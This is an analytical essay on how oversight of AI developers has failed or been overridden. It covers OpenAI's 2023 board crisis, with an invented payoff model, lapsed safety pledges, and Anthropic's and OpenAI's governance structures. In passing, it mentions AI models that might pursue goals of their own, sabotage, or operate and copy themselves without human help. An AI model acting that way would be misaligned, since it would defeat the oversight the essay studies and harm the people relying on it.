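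They think the board's case was weak. They say the dismissal came out of personal quarrels and was "justified by little more than their bruised egos". The directors felt left out after Altman met investors in the Middle East. Sutskever resented a colleague's promotion to his own level and threatened to quit. Toner published her paper while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating OpenAI, and Altman feared the paper would cause trouble for the company. Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News).

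The "bruised egos" explanation is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. WilmerHale found that the board accurately described its reasons when it said Altman had not been candid. Hwang and Lund published in December 2025, before Murati, Toner and McCauley gave their accounts to the jury. There were certainly quarrels, but several people with different interests have now described the same kind of dishonesty.

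A bigger difficulty is that the employees had not seen the evidence. They could judge how the directors had behaved since Friday and whether OpenAI would survive, but not whether Altman had misled the board.

Hwang and Lund compare OpenAI with Amazon, where more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Amazon refused. They take this as a sign that employees can enforce a mission better where there are no shareholders to please. But about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed their letter, while 450 people were a tiny fraction of Amazon's workforce. OpenAI's employees were also demanding what its investors wanted, whereas Amazon's were going against their investors. Financial interests therefore explain the difference at least as well. Hwang and Lund also accept that pressure from employees can do harm as well as good.

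Fried and Reiter agree that the directors did damage, but they don't think the outcome was healthy. They call OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Most critics fear that such guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter worry that they may do too much because they answer to nobody. They argue that OpenAI's guardians nearly wiped out the investors and then lost most of their own seats. Some of the researchers with the strongest reputations for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result". However, those departures came months later and may have had other causes.

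Fried and Reiter doubt that the crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had appointed the directors. They are probably right, but such directors might well have left Altman alone whatever he had told them.

Even if the board was wrong, that would not explain why its decision was reversed, since boards make bad decisions that stand. Hwang and Lund's explanation depends on the employees having acted for the mission, whereas *Amoral Drift* says they signed the letter for the sake of their shares.

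### A worked example

One can get some way without knowing anyone's motives, by asking what each side stood to gain. OpenAI needed its staff and Microsoft's computing power. A dismissal holds only if each party the company needs gains more by accepting it than by taking its best alternative. For every such party:

value of accepting > value of best alternative

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The points can stand for money, loyalty to Altman, belief in the mission or anything else people care about.

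Suppose an employee values working at OpenAI under a new chief executive at 50 points, and working there under Altman at 60. The pending share sale is worth another 40 points if it happens. It goes ahead if Altman returns, but has only a one-in-four chance if he doesn't, so its expected value without him is 10. Accepting the dismissal is then worth 60 points (50 + 10).

The alternative is to threaten to leave. Suppose the threat has an even chance of working. If it works, Altman comes back, the sale goes ahead and the employee gets 100 points. If it fails, the employee has to find another job at the same time as hundreds of colleagues, which is worth 10. The threat is worth:

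½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55

This is less than 60, so the employee stays. Now Microsoft offers everyone a job alongside Altman and their colleagues, worth 50 points. A failed threat costs much less than before:

½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75

Microsoft values the partnership at 70 points under a new chief executive and at 100 with Altman back. If it makes the offer and the board doesn't yield, it gets the staff but has to rebuild its products around them, which is worth 60. The offer is therefore worth 80 points (½ × 100 + ½ × 60). If Microsoft can't hire the staff, its strongest remaining move is to withhold computing power, which is worth only 40 because it would hurt Microsoft's own products too.

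| Case | Staff: accept | Staff: threaten to leave | Microsoft: accept | Microsoft: best alternative | Does the dismissal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer and pending share sale | 60 | 75 | 70 | 80 | No |
| No job offer | 60 | 55 | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| No pending share sale | 50 | 55 | 70 | 80 | No |
| Published reasons | 80 | 75 | 70 | 40 | Yes |

The job offer reverses the result. It also lowers the chance of success needed to make signing worthwhile from 56% to 20%. Each new signature made the threat more likely to succeed, which gave the remaining employees more reason to sign.

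In this example, the dismissal would still be reversed without the share sale. Employees gain less from Altman's return, and their advantage from threatening to leave falls from 15 points to 5. But a job at Microsoft is now worth as much as staying, so they would lose nothing by leaving.

In the last row, convincing reasons raise the value of working under a new chief executive from 50 points to 70. Employees then prefer to stay, and nobody accepts Microsoft's offer. Reasons that added less than 15 points would not change the result. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. By then Sutskever feared that OpenAI would be destroyed, so reasons published on Monday might have come too late even if they would have worked on Friday.

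These results depend on the numbers. If finding another job on their own is worth more than 20 points to employees instead of 10, they make the threat even without Microsoft's help. That is quite possible, since *Amoral Drift* notes that AI developers were in great demand. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) recounts that Altman returned only after Microsoft announced that it would employ everyone, but he might have returned without that offer.

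### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different things about other companies, and different facts about OpenAI would support them.

| Explanation | Prediction for other companies | Facts about OpenAI that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor execution | A board that publishes its reasons and secures a successor can dismiss a chief executive even if staff hold valuable shares | Employees who knew the board's evidence early were less likely to sign |
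| Dependence on management | Boards with their own staff and sources of information act earlier and use milder measures | Managers refused or evaded directors' requests for information |
| Money | Overseers lose when a decision threatens valuable shares, however well they handle it | Employees with more shares to sell signed sooner or in greater numbers |
| The board was wrong | Employees support the overseers when it is the chief executive who abandons the mission | WilmerHale's full report clears Altman of the main accusations |

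Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence against Altman and still supported his return, which is some reason to doubt that poor execution fully explains the reversal. But they were only two people, and both had helped cause the crisis they were trying to end. Most employees never had the chance to weigh the evidence.

Money and belief in the mission are the hardest motives to separate, because in November 2023 both gave employees a reason to want Altman back. The two would conflict if an overseer stopped a profitable release and showed the staff convincing evidence of danger. Employees would then have to choose between acting on that evidence and protecting the value of their shares. If they backed the overseer, Hwang and Lund's faith in employees would look much better justified.

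It would also help to know when the employees decided to leave. Microsoft's offer on Sunday night probably made little difference if most of them had resolved to leave by Saturday, but it may have decided the outcome if they made up their minds only after they had somewhere to go. The letter employees published on Monday can't settle this, because it already mentioned Microsoft's assurance of jobs. Messages from the weekend might show when they decided.

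## Other oversight arrangements that lapsed or were overridden

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but most of the other bodies and promises meant to restrain AGI developers had less legal force. Some lapsed before anyone tested them. In other cases, the company acted without seeking approval or changed the rules first.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build AGI, sold itself to Google in 2014 on the condition that there would be an ethics board. According to 9to5Google, which drew on an investigation by the magazine 1843, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever built.

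On paper, this arrangement gave an overseer more power than any other in this section. But neither Google nor DeepMind published the contract or said who sat on the board. DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be members, so the people meant to restrain Google may have been its own employees. The board's main power also applied only if DeepMind built AGI, so nobody knows whether Google would have respected it.

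DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more protection. According to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), they proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) recounts their argument that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

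DeepMind responded publicly that its partnership with Google had been very successful. That was true of the research, but the partnership also left DeepMind's managers with little bargaining power, because Google supplied the computing power and the money and, as the owner, could refuse their requests. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

### Google's external council

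In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise it on subjects such as facial recognition. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 signed a petition for her removal, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. Google said the council couldn't work as intended in the current environment, and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

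The council could only have given advice, so ending it removed little binding oversight. Google's employees had no obvious financial reason to oppose James, yet they helped end the council within days, which complicates the view that employees oppose overseers to protect their shares.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India without their knowledge. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft did this without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

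Microsoft denied having used GPT-4 in India when a former OpenAI employee made the accusation in the New York Times in June 2024. It later acknowledged that some Bing users had received results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it afterwards.

The episode is also relevant to the OpenAI directors' complaint that Altman kept things from them. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* recounts that he attended what was apparently a meeting of OpenAI's directors and did not mention the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

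A review board of this kind learns about a release only if one of the companies tells it. OpenAI may have protested, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and nobody outside the two companies had any say.

### OpenAI's promises to its own staff

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was a fixed amount, so it would be a shrinking share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more.

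Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything like that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI moved the team's researchers to other parts of the company, according to the Sun Journal. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and the company said that spreading the researchers across its other teams would help it reach its safety goals. That may be a reasonable way to organise research, but it left nobody who could claim the 20%. Even before then, the team's leaders could ask for the computing power and resign if they didn't get it.

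In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement forbade them even to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI such powers. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise. Equity had given OpenAI's staff much of their leverage over the board in November 2023, but the risk of losing it could well have discouraged the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety practices from talking to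 journalists, lawmakers or the board.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House that nobody could enforce. The commitments included having insiders and independent experts test their systems before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

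A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) asked the companies what they had done and had outside experts review the answers. It rated their progress on testing as good. All the companies that answered used red-teaming, in which people probe a model for flaws, and some brought in outsiders. It found that information sharing needed more work. Four signatories had founded a nonprofit for this purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, but they also funded it. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, one of the reviewers, said it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

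In 2023, leading laboratories pledged to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had, according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that August, but the announcement named no consequences for ignoring the institute's results.

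A company could also keep its promise to test its models while spending much less time testing them. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, but by 2025 it was giving some evaluators only days with its new models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule partly to automated tests. Since the White House commitments set no minimum length or standard for testing, outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether the shorter tests were as thorough.

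Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep those risks below its thresholds. Publication has gone fairly well. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies with such frameworks, though the 2025 evaluation mentioned earlier found many such frameworks weak on internal oversight.

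The companies have also disagreed with outsiders about what they promised. In August 2025, Time reported, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety testing. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. No one had the authority to settle the dispute. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid breaking the promise to stop by changing them.

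### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had made a more detailed promise to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to operate and copy itself without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below.

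Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay releasing them, or both if their capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It added in a footnote that other companies having dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have them too. Williams and Freund found only a narrow exception, for an extreme emergency such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

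Only Anthropic could enforce the pledge. Its board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outside trustees that appoints most of its directors, but no regulator, court or customer had a say.

#### How Anthropic kept it

For two years Anthropic mostly followed the policy and made small adjustments. In 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and found shortfalls, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls had posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

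The policy also made Anthropic do demanding work. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, although it wasn't sure that its models needed them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He works at Anthropic and led the later rewrite of the policy, so he is hardly neutral, though he is frank about what he thinks it got wrong. Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard before meeting it, by amending a footnote that same May so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Karnofsky thinks that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

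The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

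#### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but the stricter safeguards for more dangerous models are now mostly recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The new threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

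Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model powerful enough to transform research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until it had matched them in containing it.

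Because of these conditions, neither commitment applies in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one company is careless. A close race releases Anthropic from the first commitment, and a single rival without good safeguards releases it from the second.

In other cases, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if they rely largely on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised to be more open by publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself.

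#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) argues that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

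If Anthropic pauses alone, it removes the danger from its own models but may add danger by giving less careful companies more influence. The pause reduces the total danger only if it removes more than it adds. Nobody can measure either amount with much confidence, and under the new policy Anthropic's leaders make the estimate themselves while their company earns money from continuing.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial, and better models were available by the time such studies finished. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but an ambiguous result persuaded few people. Some of the safeguards for later levels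 might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy created bad incentives. Under its next levels, Anthropic might have had to pause for years once it declared a model dangerous enough, which put pressure on its staff to conclude that it wasn't. This is a serious objection to any rule that lets a company judge when the rule applies, but it could equally be an argument for having somebody else judge.

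Karnofsky also denies that a voluntary pause was ever the main purpose. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the general idea of such policies. METR's introduction suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, and Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy always included such a clause. Williams and Freund agree that one existed, but found that Anthropic broadened it only in the second version, in October 2024. Under the original version, a competitor's carelessness alone would probably not have triggered it.

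#### The critics' reply

Many critics accept that Anthropic faces a real problem but object that it let people believe the pledge was firm. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had relied on it when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for this. As late as May 2025, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

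The LessWrong discussion also included a more basic criticism, that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Other commenters pointed out that those leaders stood to become very rich when the company went public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who championed the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the promises.

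Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, were critical at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its escape clause while keeping the pledge for show, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the last option. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the new risk reports, although Anthropic still largely grades its own work. But they think a pause would have given governments a warning that was hard to ignore, and that a report admitting high risk won't do the same if the company releases the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments but not the openness.

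The change may conflict with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to build or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. That promise had no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could answer that it still sets its own thresholds.

Later amendments have moved the policy in different directions. Version 3.1, in April 2026, said explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, which makes the reviewers more independent of management. Version 3.4, out by July, was the fourth amendment in less than five months, and Anthropic can evidently strengthen or weaken the policy with equal ease.

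### Scoring the cases

The table applies the five-part test to each case. For OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, it scores former employees as informal overseers while the agreements still applied. The Anthropic entry covers the company's policy before version 3.0.

| Case | Sees what matters | Can decide and stop | Independent | Outside enforcement | Hard to change or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
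| DeepMind's ethics board | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's external council | Unknown | No | Partly | No | No |
| Deployment Safety Board | No | Yes, on paper | No | No | Unknown |
| Superalignment pledge | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Former OpenAI employees | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| White House commitments | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Seoul commitments | Partly | No | No | No | No |
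| Responsible Scaling Policy | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

These ratings are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. Former employees score "partly" in the last two columns because American law protects some reports to regulators regardless of contract terms.

Outside enforcement was missing most often, in six of the eight cases, and none clearly had it. The power to stop and protection against change were each missing in five. An outside enforcer would not have made every arrangement binding, since a court can't do much with a promise as vague as the White House commitments. But Microsoft would have taken a bigger risk in India if skipping the review had been illegal, and Anthropic could not have removed its pledge on its own if a regulator had needed to agree.

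The cases are a poor guide to how often oversight fails, because failures are more likely to become public. A company that delays a model at its safety committee's request has little reason to announce it. The public learned of such requests at OpenAI from court testimony. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers and managers clash 100 times and the overseers win 80. If the public hears about 5% of the wins and half of the losses, it will know of 4 wins and 10 losses, and oversight will seem to fail 71% of the time when it fails only 20%.

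## The case for binding developers through their own charters

Most of the failed arrangements were promises a company made about its own conduct and could rewrite without outside approval. Supporters of this approach want to put the overseer's powers in the company's certificate of incorporation, which managers can't change alone. Anthropic has done this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. OpenAI's charity controls the commercial company in a similar way, under conditions that two state attorneys general negotiated in 2025.

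### The argument for insiders

Stopping a dangerous model requires knowing about it, and directors are well placed to find out. They sit in the meetings where managers present their plans, and they can demand documents that an outside evaluator would have to negotiate for. They can also act quickly, whereas a legislature can take years to pass a law. In November 2023, four OpenAI directors signed a document on a Thursday, and by Friday afternoon the company had a different chief executive.

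The other half of the argument is that courts can enforce a charter. A Delaware company's certificate of incorporation binds its directors, managers and shareholders, and judges can set aside actions that violate it. If an overseer removed a director who then refused to leave, it could ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to rule on who held the seat. An amendment that takes away the special rights of one class of shares generally needs that class's approval, so an overseer that holds the class can block changes to its own rights. Nobody outside Anthropic had that power when the company dropped its pledge to pause.

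Investors can also learn from a charter what they are buying. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who bought shares after that warning have less reason to feel cheated if the directors delay a product for safety.

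OpenAI's board had the legal authority in 2023 and lost anyway, but defenders of charters can answer that the board was badly designed. Its six members chose their own successors and depended on the chief executive for information. Becoming a public benefit corporation would not have fixed this. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company didn't think that status was enough for itself, so it created the trust to have people with no financial stake in it choose most of the directors.

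### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its trustees serve a purpose, whereas trustees normally manage property for particular people. The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no claim on Anthropic's profits.

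The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard.

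Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. That doubt should weaken as people the founders did not pick replace the first trustees. Bernanke and Stubbs joined in 2026, long after the trustees had begun electing their own successors. But people often choose successors like themselves, so the founders' influence could outlast the trustees they helped choose.

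Another concern is that none of the four sitting trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds matter little if they only have to pick good directors, but more if they have to judge for themselves whether those directors are ignoring a danger.

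#### Four directors of seven

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was due to gain more seats as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It now has the right to elect four of seven.

The trust's right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors doesn't always give it a majority of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, lists the directors as of early October 2026. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Dario Amodei could break a three-to-three tie, so the trust's directors couldn't outvote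 the others. The trustees could change this by filling the fourth seat.

The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade their elected directors to do it or replace them with people who would. They would also have to act through the directors to stop a release. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the trust does not manage the company's daily operations, so its influence depends on the directors' judgment and how closely the trustees follow their work.

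The trust's directors do hold the most relevant positions. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). But Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's own managers, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

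### The founders' vote and the flotation

Anthropic's stock market listing brought in public investors and gave its founders a new source of control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
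| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more shares can't dilute it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei does not control it alone. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders.

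The voting power of Anthropic's seven founders is much larger than their financial stake. Together they own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. If they do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

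The pledge weakens the founders' financial reason to release a risky model but doesn't remove it. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the flotation, the remaining 2% would be worth about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion for each founder.

#### Pressure from shareholders

Anthropic's public investors have little formal power to put its mission under pressure, although critics of charters often expect investors to do this after a flotation. The company warned them that they generally can't affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Before the flotation, holders of preferred shares elected one director. Investors have since lost that seat, and the founders' vote now decides all three seats outside the trust's control.

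Investors can still apply pressure without votes. Employees own shares whose price they can now check every day, and many would lose money if it fell after a delayed release. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can hardly afford unless its revenue keeps growing. He also counts $131 billion on hand, so the company could probably survive a short delay. Amazon and Google's Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, but Anthropic depends on both companies for computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about this kind of supplier, and a special class of shares does not protect a company from one.

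The founders' protection from investors is therefore useful if the founders want to put safety first and investors object, but it does not restrain the founders themselves. Outsiders have to rely on the trust's four directors to do that.

The founders' special vote will eventually end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic starts a 450-day transition and then takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for new shareholders to replace those directors quickly. The Class T share has no expiry date, so Anthropic will probably depend more on the trustees once most of its founders have left.

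### Who can overrule the trust

Whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can bind the company depends on who can change the trust. Its designers wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

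The certificate of incorporation is more reassuring. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* discusses a version in which the Class T share lasts until the trust itself decides to convert it into ordinary stock. loops found that the pre-IPO certificate required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shares.

These accounts can both be right, because the trust has its own agreement. The certificate protects the rights of whoever holds the Class T share, but the trust agreement governs that holder. Someone who could amend the agreement might therefore replace the trustees or limit their powers without changing the certificate. In early October 2026, loops wrote that the agreement was not public and that it presumably let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Outsiders at that point couldn't look up how large the majority had to be.

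Fried and Reiter see such an override as an advantage. They worry about mission guardians who answer to nobody, and they prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can terminate the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). Trustees can make mistakes, and without an override the company could be stuck with incompetent ones.

The flotation seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can do so if they act together. That could be one of the limited matters on which employees vote with their Class E shares.

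If he is right, the people who can overrule Anthropic's trust are much like those who defeated OpenAI's board. In 2023 OpenAI's staff and senior managers threatened to leave because they had no legal way to overturn the directors' decision, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders would have a lawful procedure for overruling the trust. The trust could hold out against investors who wanted faster releases, or against the founders if most employees took its side, but probably not against the founders and staff together. Hwang and Lund, who think employees can protect a company's mission, might welcome this, but employees who own shares would again have to weigh a warning against their own wealth.

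Purpose trusts don't have ordinary beneficiaries who could sue to make the trustees do their job, so the designers gave this right to Anthropic itself and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These are the parties the trustees are supposed to restrain. They might well sue trustees for interfering too much, but have little reason to sue them for being too lenient.

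### OpenAI since October 2025

Unlike Anthropic's structure, OpenAI's has an outside enforcer, California's attorney general. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI's restructuring plans for a year and a half. The restructuring, in October 2025, gave the OpenAI Foundation a 26% stake in the commercial company alongside its power to appoint and remove the directors. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and keep OpenAI in California.

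Those concessions, including the Safety and Security Committee's right to halt a release, went into the memorandum that Bonta can enforce in court. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

The protection lasts only as long as the attorney general is willing to keep it. Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask for changes to the memorandum if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price. A later attorney general might also be more sympathetic to such a request than Bonta.

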